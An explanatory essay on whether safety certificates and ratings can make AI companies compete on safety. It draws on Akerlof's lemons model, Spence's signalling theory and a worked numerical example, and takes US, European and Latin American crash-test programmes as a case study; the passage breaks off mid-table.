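# Can security as a selling point drive a race to the top in AI safety?

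## Why competition might raise or lower safety

AI companies compete on price, speed and capability. Some say they also compete on safety, and that this will make the whole industry safer. The argument is that customers prefer suppliers they trust, so a more careful company takes business from its rivals until they match it, and standards rise without government orders. This is usually called a race to the top. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, uses the phrase this way (Fortune, 2025). Some advocates of American technology extend the idea to exports, expecting foreign buyers to choose American AI because they trust it. Wilson (2024) argues in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that businesses won't use AI they don't trust, and that safety testing would give them grounds for trust, much as people board planes because they expect them to stay in the air.

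Sceptics reply that customers can't see safety, only signs of it such as a website badge or an announcement, which are much cheaper than safety work. If customers reward badges, suppliers will produce badges and leave the product unchanged. If customers reward neither, suppliers may race to the bottom, cutting standards because safety work takes money or time and brings no sales. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) called the present arrangement, a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' cash, a recipe for the worst outcomes. Karpf also quoted Amodei agreeing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Both sides accept that competition can raise or lower safety, but they disagree about whether AI customers can and will push it upwards.

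### Safety, security and theater

AI safety means keeping an AI system from causing harm, whether through its own behaviour or through misuse. Security means protecting a system and its data from attackers and unwanted access, including by governments. Writers draw the line between the two differently. For example, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts protection against misuse as security. The distinction matters commercially because a bank that rents a cloud service suffers when thieves copy its data, so it has its own reason to pay for security, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

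A rating is a public grade on a common scale, which lets buyers compare products. A certificate is a third party's statement that a supplier meets a standard. It is usually pass or fail, so a supplier that barely meets the standard gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds it. Suppliers often hire and pay the firm that checks them, called the assessor.

Security theater means measures that make people feel protected without making them safer. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist and writer, coined the term for the book *Beyond Fear*, according to the word history *Security Theater*. It caught on after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mostly to describe airport checks. Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) includes the example of guards who look at photo IDs in office lobbies, though nobody has explained how having an ID protects the building. It also includes the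 National Guard troops posted at American airports after the attacks, who had no bullets in their guns.

In *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, Schneier argued that people notice the gap between feeling safe and being safe when they have enough good and bad examples and emotion doesn't cloud their judgment. People can learn from crime figures that a burglar alarm is useless. But if a country has had no terrorist attacks before or after installing a new defence, nobody can tell whether the defence worked. The rare catastrophes that worry some AI developers most would be at least as hard to learn from.

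### Why buyers can't judge for themselves

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of the buyer's difficulty, using the example of used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or a "lemon" (a bad one), but a buyer doesn't, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the cars left on sale are worse than before.

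Akerlof showed that this can stop trade entirely. In his example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of 1, however, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell, and the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75 and won't pay 1. At a price of 0.75, owners of the better cars in that group drop out too, leaving an average quality of 0.375, worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars sell.

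*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) applied the argument to computer security. It discussed Secustick, a USB memory stick approved by French intelligence that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Testers at the website Tweakers.net found that it had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could bypass the password, and that it didn't even encrypt the data. Schneier, a security professional, admitted that he couldn't tell good encrypted sticks from bad ones by their makers' claims. Good security takes longer to design and test and limits what a product can do, so insecure products reach the shops sooner, with more features and at lower prices. More than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Schneier recalled, without offering measurements, that the winners were the ones that were easy to set up.

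AI buyers may be worse off than the used-car buyers in Akerlof's model, who learn a car's quality by driving it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, note that users often can't verify an AI system's quality even after using it. Askell and colleagues add that waiting for failures is a poor way to learn when a failure might be irreversible. The seller may not know the system's quality either. A post on the blog Financial Cryptography (2006) argued that security doesn't fit Akerlof's model because neither buyer nor seller knows how secure a product is. If that holds for AI safety, as it partly does because current methods for testing models are imperfect, someone has to produce the missing knowledge before a certificate can pass it on.

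Economists have argued that markets where buyers cannot judge quality can correct themselves through disclosure. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will do so to avoid being taken for average. Buyers then expect less of the remaining sellers, so the second best publishes too, and this process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst has published nothing. Erlei and colleagues observe that in practice it often stops partway. Sellers publish the flattering results, withhold the others, or add complexity until nobody can compare.

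Their own experiment suggests that even partial information helps, up to a point. Participants did prediction tasks over ten rounds and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing participants each system's accuracy score, without information about the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But participants with full information still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about a fifth less than they could have. The scores were truthful and measured accuracy, which is much easier to measure than safety.

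### When buyers can believe a signal

Akerlof listed several institutions that arise to counter the problem, including guarantees, which shift risk to the seller, and brand names, which let customers punish a seller by not buying again. How much a guarantee helps depends on its terms. *Cyber warranties* analyzes 15 security-product warranties and suggests that they transfer little risk, though they do force sellers to be open about what their products can't do.

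The general condition comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who can see how much schooling an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. Suppose a weaker worker is worth 1 to an employer and a stronger worker is worth 2. Each unit of schooling costs the weaker worker 1 and the stronger worker 0.5, and it has no effect on productivity. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 minus 1.5, or 0.5, which is less than the 1 they can earn without schooling, so they skip it. A stronger worker is left with 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, so they get it. Employers' guess that workers with more schooling are more productive therefore turns out to be right.

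Any bar between 1 and 2 units gives the same sorting. Everybody clears a bar below 1 and nobody tries to clear one above 2, so neither distinguishes anyone. A signal separates good from bad only if it costs the bad more. An AI certificate that a careless company can get as easily as a careful one therefore doesn't help anyone tell them apart, however long the standard behind it.

Spence added that a signal may work for some kinds of job and fail for others, because the cost of acquiring it depends on one ability and not another. Good record-keeping makes a data-security certificate cheaper to obtain, but it doesn't necessarily make a company better at stopping its model from deceiving users.

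### An example with numbers

How much does care cost in AI? Wilson put a high-quality set of pre-release tests at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million spent on training Google's Gemini. That counts only the tests. Askell and colleagues also count research, delay, performance given up, and products a company decides not to sell, and Amodei has said that Anthropic's safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear, as Fortune (2026) reported. Delay may be the largest item. If the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, one that skimps on safety to go faster lowers its rivals' chances, and they have reason to skimp as well. They may all finish in the order they would have finished anyway, with riskier products. (Askell and colleagues concede that if coming first is worth little, this pressure weakens.)

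Suppose a careful supplier costs 100 to run and a careless one costs 80. Buyers who can tell them apart would pay 120 for the careful product and 85 for the careless one. If sellers charge exactly what buyers would pay, the careful supplier earns 20 and the careless one earns 5, so the careless company has a good reason to reform.

If buyers can't tell careful products from careless ones, all products sell at the same price, and every supplier saves 20 by being careless. Buyers come to expect carelessness, the price falls to 85, and each supplier earns 5. Nobody supplies the careful product, even though buyers would pay 35 more for it and it costs only 20 more to make. This differs from Akerlof's used-car market, where good cars exist but their owners keep them.

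A certificate can fix this. It costs a careful supplier *c*, and getting the same certificate by cheating costs *k*, perhaps by forging records or finding an assessor who doesn't check.

| What the supplier does | Price | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care and gets certified properly | 120 | 100 + *c* | 20 − *c* |
| Takes no care, has no certificate | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| Takes no care and cheats its way to a certificate | 120 | 80 + *k* | 40 − *k* |

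A supplier gains from an honest certificate if 20 − *c* is more than 5, so the certificate has to cost less than 15. Suppliers will stay honest only if 40 − *k* is less than 20 − *c*. Cheating therefore has to cost over 20 more than getting the certificate honestly, because a cheat saves 20 on care. When an honest certificate costs 10, the honest supplier earns 10. If cheating costs 25, the cheat earns 15, others copy the cheat, and buyers eventually stop believing the certificate, which takes the price back to 85. If cheating costs 35, the cheat earns 5, less than the honest supplier.

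A cheaper certificate is therefore an improvement only if the assessor checks just as thoroughly. An assessor who cuts the fee by skipping checks lowers *k* along with *c*, but suppliers stay honest because of the gap between the two.

Both thresholds stay the same if sellers don't keep the whole gain. If competition pushes the certified price down to 100 + *c* and the careless price down to 80, buyers keep 20 − *c* on a certified product and 5 on a careless one, so they still want the certified one only if *c* is below 15. A cheat still profits unless *k* is at least *c* + 20.

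### Harm to people who bought nothing

All of this depends on buyers wanting care for their own benefit. Suppose they would pay only 100 for the careful product, because most of the harm it avoids would have fallen on other people. The careful supplier then earns nothing even before paying for a certificate, while the careless one still earns 5. Even a free and perfectly accurate certificate would not make care profitable, because buyers would know what they were getting and still not value it enough.

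Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and so doesn't affect the price. Suppose each careless product does 40 of damage to outsiders and each careful one does none. The seller then earns 5 from a careless sale, while outsiders lose 40. The seller would still earn 5 if the damage were 4,000.

AI can harm both the customers who buy it and people who don't. A customer whose supplier leaks its files, or whose AI agent deletes them, can take its money elsewhere. Other victims have no such option. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, whose errors hurt the accused and not the courts that buy it. Amodei (2026) described more severe risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or to build a biological weapon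 depends on its developer's safeguards and testing, and that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it. Most people at risk from a biological weapon would not be customers of the company whose model helped to make it.

Competition is therefore likely to do more for customers' data than for the public's safety. The model is a little too bleak because it assumes that companies and buyers care only about money, a simplification that Askell and colleagues also make but say they don't find plausible. Buyers may also fear the embarrassment of having used a product that hurt others, so the price they are willing to pay may reflect some of that harm.

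The law offers a more dependable correction. If courts made the careless supplier pay for the 40 of damage, its costs would rise to 120 and it would lose 35 on every sale. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market together put this kind of pressure on them. Safety tests are also compulsory in aviation, which makes the comparison with aviation a weaker argument for leaving AI safety to customers. Wilson in fact wanted Congress to require testing. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei has also asked for legislation, warning that big tech shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself.

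### Four questions

Several steps separate a supplier's claims about safety from an actual gain in safety, and a market can fail at any of them. The answers to four questions show where, and the questions apply to cars and cloud services as much as to AI.

1. Does someone independent measure safety, in a way that lets buyers compare suppliers? A supplier's own figures don't count, and a certificate that every supplier holds gives buyers nothing to choose by.
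2. Do buyers act on the result? Economists separate stated preference, what people say matters to them, from revealed preference, what their purchases show. Surveys capture only what people say.
3. Do sellers change the product? They might instead prepare for the particular test, improve only the version that the assessor sees, or spend the money on publicity.
4. Does harm fall? Here the count has to include the people who bought nothing, and it has to separate the effect of competition from that of laws and better technology arriving at the same time.

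## Crash ratings in the United States and Europe

A test drive shows how a car handles but not how well it protects people in a crash. A carmaker that spends money on a stronger body therefore has much the same trouble proving it as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's model. To try to fix this, independent organisations crash new cars under controlled conditions and publish ratings. They have done so for decades in countries that count road deaths carefully, so all four questions have at least a rough answer for crash ratings.

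### Who tests the cars and who pays

The US government runs the oldest programme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, started it in 1978. One of its official goals is to encourage market forces that push manufacturers to make safer cars, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The government funds the programme and, from early on, intended it to drive a race to the top.

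The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a non-profit funded by American car insurers, which pay out after crashes and so gain when cars protect people better. It began rating cars in 1995. Insurers have given IIHS and its sister data institute about $600 million in total.

Euro NCAP dates from 1996 and published its first results in early 1997. It belongs to neither a government nor the car industry, and it lists governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers as its backers. Under its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), however, whoever nominates a car pays for the tests and normally picks the laboratory, and the nominator is often the manufacturer. This looks like a supplier hiring its own assessor.

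The rest of the protocol makes this less worrying. Euro NCAP writes the tests, approves the laboratories and publishes the result. It decides how to obtain the cars, which must be randomly selected production models. No make can go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row. If inspectors find a prototype part in a test car, Euro NCAP repeats the test and imposes stricter selection on the manufacturer's next two models. Such rules raise *k*, the cost of cheating in the earlier numerical example.

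Carmakers also can't avoid a bad rating by not requesting a test, because any Euro NCAP member can nominate a model and pay to have it tested. This addresses the problem of sellers publishing only flattering results. About 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*.

### From a crash to a grade

NCAP's original test drives a car straight into a barrier with dummies in the front seats. Sensors measure the forces on each dummy's head and chest, and NHTSA converts them into a probability of serious injury. NHTSA first published the raw scores, but it switched to stars in 1994 after finding that the scores' apparent precision confused people. Until 2011, a probability of 10% or less earned five stars, 11% to 20% earned four, 21% to 35% three, 36% to 45% two, and anything higher one.

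Hitting a fixed barrier is like hitting an identical car, so frontal ratings are comparable only between vehicles of similar weight. A small car with five stars may protect its driver less well than a heavy pickup with three.

IIHS grades a car good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test. In its original side test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the car at 31 mph. IIHS then grades the car's structure and four body regions on each of two dummies, one in the driver's seat and one behind it. Each region gets the grade of its worst measurement. The structure grade depends on how far the pillar between the front and rear doors ends up from the middle of the driver's seat. At least 12.5 cm is good, and 5 to 12.4 cm is acceptable.

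IIHS then adds up demerits. A good sub-grade adds none, an acceptable one adds 2, a marginal one adds between 4 and 10, and a poor one adds 10 or 20, with injuries to the neck and torso adding the most. A car with a total of up to 6 is rated good, 8 to 20 acceptable, 22 to 32 marginal, and 34 or more poor. A car with a poor structure and unhurt dummies gets 10 demerits and is acceptable overall. If both dummies also have marginal torso results, the total is 30 and the car is marginal. Cars that do well across all the tests can earn a badge called Top Safety Pick, and IIHS changes its criteria most years.

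Crash ratings generally measure safety beyond the legal minimum. American carmakers self-certify that their cars meet federal minimum standards. When GAO reviewed NCAP, the program ran its crash tests 5 mph faster than the federal compliance tests to reveal differences between cars that had all passed. To earn a "good" grade in IIHS's roof test, a roof had to withstand four times the car's weight. A car that just met the federal standard updated in 2009 would have scored in the lower part of IIHS's "marginal" band. Euro NCAP's *How to read the stars* explains that a car with zero stars is legal to sell in Europe.

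### What buyers do with the grades

In a 2010 poll, 86% of American licensed drivers said safety was a very important consideration when buying a vehicle, but this is easy to say in a poll and may not match what they buy.

IIHS telephoned managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships to find out what people actually bought (Cicchino, *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, 2013). It had just published results for small SUVs in a difficult new crash test, in which the Subaru Forester did very well and the Jeep Patriot was rated poor. Dealers who supplied figures sold 1,243 Foresters in the week before the announcement and 1,422 in the week after, a rise of 14%. Patriot sales fell 2%, from 426 to 419. An earlier survey of Volvo dealers had found a 41% rise for the S60, which had also performed well. Adrian Lund, then IIHS's president, said "Safety sells" in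 IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013).

The Forester figure is less reliable than it looks because it compares two single weeks, and the second included the Saturday of a holiday weekend, when many dealers hold sales. Sales of Subaru's other models also rose about 9% that week, although the test results were not about them. IIHS attributes this to a halo effect for the brand, but it could also reflect something else Subaru was doing at the time. The holiday alone doesn't explain the increase, since Jeep's total sales rose by only 1%.

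The survey also suggests that bad ratings did little to put buyers off. News reports of the tests reached an estimated television audience of 63 million, but only 14 of the 275 Jeep dealers said that any customer had second thoughts because of the crash tests, and the average number of enquiries about the Patriot rose from 8.7 to 9.7 a week. Only 38% of the Jeep managers knew about the poor rating before the interviewer called, while 93% of the Subaru managers knew about their good one. Dealers had good reason to learn and pass on only the good ratings.

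Better evidence comes from sales records. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) used monthly US sales from 2013 to 2017 for 1,727 combinations of model and model year to estimate how demand varied with price, size, fuel costs, age, recent redesigns and whether the car held a Top Safety Pick badge. Demand was higher for cars with a badge. One version of the analysis compares each model with itself in other years and implies that a badge raises sales by more than a third, other things equal. Some of that increase may come from advertising, because the analysis can't fully rule out that carmakers advertise more when they seek a badge. In the main version, the badge was worth a median of $48 million in profit over a model's first two years on sale, though less than $17 million for a quarter of models.

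Liu and colleagues then added each car's average grade across the separate crash tests to their analysis and detected no effect on sales. Anyone can look up these grades on the IIHS website and compare cars in some detail, but buyers responded to the part of the rating that works like a certificate.

Cars with the same badge differ a good deal in safety. Driver deaths were 9.95 per million vehicles per quarter in cars without a badge and 7.88 in cars with one. But when Liu and colleagues estimated the rate due to the car's design alone, it ranged from 6.82 to 8.50 for the middle half of badged cars and was 5.54 for the safest. In their simulations, showing buyers a single numerical score instead of a badge cut driver deaths by 7.4%, or by 5.2% once carmakers had adjusted their prices. Giving the same number of badges to the cars that were actually the safest cut deaths by 3.8%.

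### How carmakers responded

Many European carmakers opposed the ratings when Euro NCAP began, saying that its standards were neither practical nor affordable, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). One complaint was that no car could ever earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but cars began earning them in July 1997, a few months after the first results. The Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars in 2001, according to the European Commission. The industry then suggested that five stars were too much to expect of a very small car, until the Renault Modus earned them in 2004. By then several manufacturers were using the stars in their advertising.

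In the United States, a new crash test led manufacturers to redesign many cars within four years. In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. The test imitates clipping a tree or the corner of an oncoming car, and it's hard to pass because the impact misses the main structure that absorbs energy in a frontal crash. The average grade that year was about marginal. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 models, and almost three quarters of those earned a good rating.

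Carmakers make most improvements when they redesign a model, about every five years. Liu and colleagues found that a model newly earned a badge about 14% of the time when its maker had just redesigned it, and 3% of the time otherwise. Much of the cost of safety is therefore a fixed cost of development. Even a successful new test takes years to improve the cars on sale, and longer to improve the cars on the road.

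Carmakers also design cars to meet the grade thresholds. Liu and colleagues plotted the side-test measurements of cars from 2005 and 2015 and found many results clustered just on the better side of IIHS's thresholds, more so in 2015. A car that barely meets a threshold gets the same grade as one that meets it easily, so carmakers have little commercial reason to go further.

### The side that IIHS didn't test

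IIHS at first ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many trips have no passenger. In 2016, it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results.

| Small SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side | What engineers found on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson, 2016 | Good | Good | Structure held up about as well |
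| Buick Encore, 2015 | Good | Acceptable | Same structure, but a dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| Honda CR-V, 2015 | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5, 2015 | Good | Acceptable | Much more intrusion, though both sides looked alike |
| Nissan Rogue, 2014 | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and a door pillar tore off |
| Subaru Forester, 2014 | Good | Marginal | Much more intrusion, though both sides looked alike |
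| Toyota RAV4, 2015 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and a door came open |

Only one of the seven vehicles protected the front passenger as well as the driver. The Forester, whose good result had apparently brought buyers into showrooms in 2013, was marginal for the passenger.

Normal variation between tests could explain the small differences between sides in the Tucson and the CR-V, and the bracing for a steering wheel and pedals stiffens the driver's side of any car. But Mueller and Nolan (2016) concluded in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* that the main reason for the difference between sides was that the passenger's side of the cabin caved in further. Manufacturers usually pass the test by strengthening the cabin with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal, and some had evidently done this only on the driver's side. This was not visible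 on the Forester or the CX-5.

IIHS also ran its older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both would have earned a good rating. Carmakers strengthened the parts of the car that would be tested. Testers in countries that drive on the left run a version of the older test on the American passenger's side, so carmakers that sold one design worldwide had to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so foreign testing did not give carmakers the same reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

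David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, defended the carmakers' decision to fix the driver's side first, saying "we encouraged them to do that in the short term" if it meant improving more vehicles sooner. That's reasonable, because a car on the road always has a driver, and fixing one side now may save more people than fixing both at the next redesign. But it doesn't explain why the carmakers advertised a good rating without mentioning the passenger side, or what would have made them fix that side if IIHS hadn't checked.

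IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017 and planned to make it a condition for one of its awards. The cars that received this rating in 2017 averaged 2.3 on the passenger side and 3.4 on the driver's side, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). Carmakers then responded again, sometimes crudely. Jeep added a large bracket behind the Wrangler's right front wheel, which off-road drivers dislike because it hangs low, according to The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts*.

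### What happens when every car passes

A safety rating becomes less useful as more cars score well. By 2005, most cars earned four or five stars from NCAP, and GAO warned that the programme gave manufacturers little reason to improve and buyers little help in comparing cars. The government was also about to raise the speed of the legal frontal test to match NCAP's, which would have removed the difference between the rating test and the legal minimum. NHTSA toughened the ratings for 2011 with stricter thresholds, more injury measurements, a smaller dummy and a crash into a pole.

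IIHS tends to replace a test once carmakers have mastered it. It dropped the roof test in 2022, when almost every vehicle was earning a good rating. It has since revised its original frontal test by adding a rear-seat dummy the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old. Carmakers had spent years improving the front seats, where the dummies were, and many rear seats still lacked belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then loosen slightly to reduce the force on the chest. By 2025 the revised test was the hardest IIHS ran. The Toyota RAV4 was rated marginal and the Honda CR-V poor.

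Euro NCAP reviews its criteria every three years, and a rating expires after six. By 2025 its tests had become easy to pass again. Euro NCAP tested 108 new cars that year and reported that 98% of models scored four stars or more. In the November round, 18 of 23 cars got five stars (Euro NCAP, 2025).

Euro NCAP's 2026 rules, its biggest overhaul in years, cover four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and rescue after a crash. Tests now consider a wider range of body sizes, partly by computer simulation, and electric door handles must keep working after a crash. Crash protection is scored out of 100 points: 40 for frontal impacts, 35 for side impacts, 20 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 5 for rear impacts. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment* (2026) limits a car to four stars if any body region is rated red.

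The first two cars tested under the new rules, a BMW and a Zeekr (a Chinese make), both got five stars in July 2026. In September, three of four cars did, counting only standard equipment. In November, nine of ten did, and the Nissan Leaf got four (Hesse 2026, *Euro NCAP 2026*). Across the three rounds, 14 of 16 cars got five stars, a higher share than in the last big round under the old rules.

This may be less damning than it sounds. Manufacturers see the rules in advance and can design for them, which is what the ratings are meant to encourage, and those who ask for an early test are probably ready for it. Any driver can see some of the changes. The new rules reward physical switches for basic functions, and in October 2026 Euro NCAP announced on its *Press & media* page that buttons were back. But the Zeekr, which works many of its controls through a touchscreen, scored poorly for them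 and still got five stars. Buyers who look only at the stars will again find it hard to tell new cars apart.

A few carmakers settle for fewer than five stars. The Cupra Raval, a Spanish electric car, got four stars in September 2026 and five with an optional safety pack (Euro NCAP, 2026). It scored 91% for crash protection but, according to Burnett (2026), lost points because electronic aids for avoiding accidents weren't standard. Euro NCAP bases the main rating on equipment fitted to every version sold in Europe (the same carmakers have sold weaker cars in poorer markets). It allows a second, higher rating only if the manufacturer commits to fitting the pack to at least half the cars it sells and shows the lower rating in its marketing. The pack can't include airbags or a stronger body, so carmakers can't sell basic crash protection as an extra.

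Dacia, Renault's budget brand, is more openly sceptical. Luke Broad, its UK brand director, told Auto Express that Dacia's cars meet or exceed all requirements, that safety technology adds cost, and that it's "up to the customer to decide" whether to pay for it. That's a fair argument for equipment that protects only the customer, and a rating helps the customer decide. The argument is weaker for automatic brakes that stop a car from hitting a cyclist.

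### How many lives the ratings saved

In IIHS's own study from June 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimated that car improvements made in response to its crash tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. They valued those lives at $538 billion, almost 900 times what insurers had paid in.

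The method has two steps. First, for each test, Schumacher and colleagues compared death rates per registered vehicle between cars rated good and all the others. Among people wearing seat belts, the rate in side crashes was 47% lower in cars with a good side rating. They call this figure the test's effectiveness, *E*. Second, they asked how many people would have died if the share of rated cars with a good grade had stayed where it was at the start. If *F* people died in a given year, and the share of good cars had risen from *G₀* to *G*, then

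lives saved = *F* × *E* × (*G* − *G₀*) / (1 − *E* × *G*).

The formula includes a division because *F* counts deaths after the improvement, while the estimate depends on how many people would have died without it. Suppose 1,000 people died in side crashes in a year, the share of good cars had risen from 10% to 90%, and *E* is 0.47. The numerator is 1,000 × 0.47 × 0.8, or 376, and the denominator is 1 − 0.47 × 0.9, or 0.577. Dividing gives about 650 lives saved, so about 1,650 people would have died without the improvement.

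The original frontal test accounts for 24,920 of the lives saved, more than half the total. The side test accounts for 18,224 and the roof test for 1,432. Adding the passenger's side to the small overlap test has saved only an estimated 185, because the change is recent and few cars on the road were built for it.

Both steps are open to doubt. The formula attributes to IIHS every improvement that earned a car a good grade, but over the same period legal standards tightened, NCAP ran its own tests, and carmakers learned to build better cars. Schumacher and colleagues tried to limit this problem by counting only cars with front airbags and, once federal rules on them were final, only those with side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids. Different cut-off dates gave totals between about 50,000 and 55,000 before adjusting for seat-belt use. These restrictions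 account for particular equipment, but they can't show how much stronger car bodies would have become anyway. NHTSA faced the same problem in 2024 when it estimated the lives saved by vehicle safety technology. Apart from NCAP's first few years, it didn't credit any lives to a testing programme, because it had already counted the improvements under other headings.

The best support for IIHS's assumption is the poor result for the passenger's side. Both sides of a car are subject to the same laws and designed by the same engineers with the same technology, and the main difference was that IIHS had tested only the driver's side. In 2012, before carmakers had responded, the driver's side had an average grade of about 2. Five years later it had reached 3.4, while the untested passenger's side averaged 2.3. Carmakers seem to have left alone what wasn't graded. However, the small overlap tests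 account for fewer than 4,000 of the 48,352 lives, and this pattern may not hold for the older tests.

The other doubt is that cautious drivers, who would have fewer fatal crashes in any car, may choose cars with good ratings. Schumacher and colleagues separated people who wore seat belts from those who didn't, but didn't adjust for age, sex or the weight of the car. They point out that earlier studies which did adjust got similar results.

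A 2005 study by C. M. Farmer tried to separate the effect of the car from that of the driver by looking at crashes between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good and the other poor. The two cars exert the same force on each other, so a difference in who survives should be due to the cars. In head-on crashes, the driver of the good car had 74% lower odds of dying, with a margin of error from 28% to 91%. Across all crashes the odds were 34% lower, but the margin of error included the possibility of no effect.

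Liu and colleagues doubt that even this removes the driver's influence, since the faster car may roll over or leave the road after the impact. A car that just misses a badge is nearly as strong as one that just earns it, but buyers can see only the badge. So if the badge still predicts deaths after accounting for the crash measurements behind it, it must reflect the sort of people who buy badged cars. The badge did still predict deaths. Habits alone made drivers of badged cars about 22% less likely to die. The badge also predicted which driver survived in 3,741 two-car crashes that killed exactly one of the two drivers.

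That 22% is more than IIHS's estimate of the original frontal test's effectiveness for people wearing seat belts, which is 19%, so careful drivers could account for all of that benefit. For side crashes, if drivers account for a 22% reduction in risk, the 47% reduction shrinks to about 32% for the car, and the 650 lives in the example above become about 360. This is only a rough guide, because a badge and a good grade in one test aren't the same thing.

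Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that the crash measurements mattered more than the drivers' habits. Newer designs were safer, but the researchers found no sign of further improvement once they accounted for the measurements from IIHS's frontal and side tests, so the tests evidently measure what kills people. Cars became safer in the ways that IIHS grades, and the evidence from the passenger's side suggests that the grades were part of the cause. The ratings have probably saved many thousands of lives, though probably fewer than IIHS's estimate of 48,352. That estimate may also miss some lives saved, because it leaves out cars that IIHS never rated and people whose seat-belt use was unknown.

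European figures have similar problems. The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating, but it credits legislation as well as Euro NCAP for the change in car design.

### People outside the car

Carmakers responded less to crash ratings for pedestrians than to ratings for the people in the car, who are usually the buyer and the buyer's family. Euro NCAP used to publish a separate pedestrian grade. It was as independent and public as the occupant grade, but buyers had little personal reason to act on it. While carmakers were racing to five stars for protecting occupants, the European Commission described their response on pedestrians as very poor. Only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection, and fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission expected improvement only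 when new legislation came into force.

Weight is a similar problem. A heavier car protects its own occupants but endangers everyone else, and GAO noted in 2005 that NCAP's tests didn't fully address what large vehicles do to small ones. Liu and colleagues left weight out of their proposed score because including it might have steered buyers towards heavier cars that are more dangerous to other people.

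Euro NCAP now counts pedestrian protection toward a car's overall rating. A carmaker that ignores pedestrians loses as much as a fifth of its points for crash protection, so buyers who want five stars to protect their own families also help pay for the safety of strangers.

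## The same carmakers in India, Latin America and Africa

Many of the companies that redesigned their cars to do well in IIHS and Euro NCAP crash tests also sell cars in countries that had no independent crash tests of new models until the 2010s. A reputation for safety earned in American tests may not help a buyer in Mexico or India, either because the buyer hasn't heard of it or because the company sells a different car there under the same badge.

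Global NCAP began in 2011 and belongs to a British charity. It helps poorer countries set up rating programmes and crash-tests cars itself where none exists. Its partner Latin NCAP has rated cars in Latin America and the Caribbean since 2010. Both also campaign for tougher laws and choose which cars to compare, so their tests can show that a safety gap exists but not how common such gaps are.

### Two cars with the same badge

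In 2022, Global NCAP crashed the cheapest saloon Hyundai sold in Mexico, the Grand i10, into the cheapest it sold in the United States, the Accent. The Accent protected its driver well, but a driver in the Grand i10 would probably have had life-threatening injuries.

Peugeot's safety gap was between cars sold in neighbouring countries. For Global NCAP's *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates ‘zero star’ double standard*, testers anonymously bought a Partner Patagónica in Argentina and a Rifter in Chile, and crashed one into the other. Both cars were new and legal where they were sold, but Peugeot had developed the Partner in the late 1990s.

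| Car | Sold in | Built in | Standard equipment | Protection for adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Accent | United States | Mexico | Six airbags, stability control | Good for the driver, stable structure |
| Hyundai Grand i10 | Mexico | India | Two airbags | Poor for the driver, unstable structure, equivalent to zero stars |
| Peugeot Rifter | Chile | Europe | Six airbags, stability control | Good for the driver's head and neck, adequate for the chest, stable structure |
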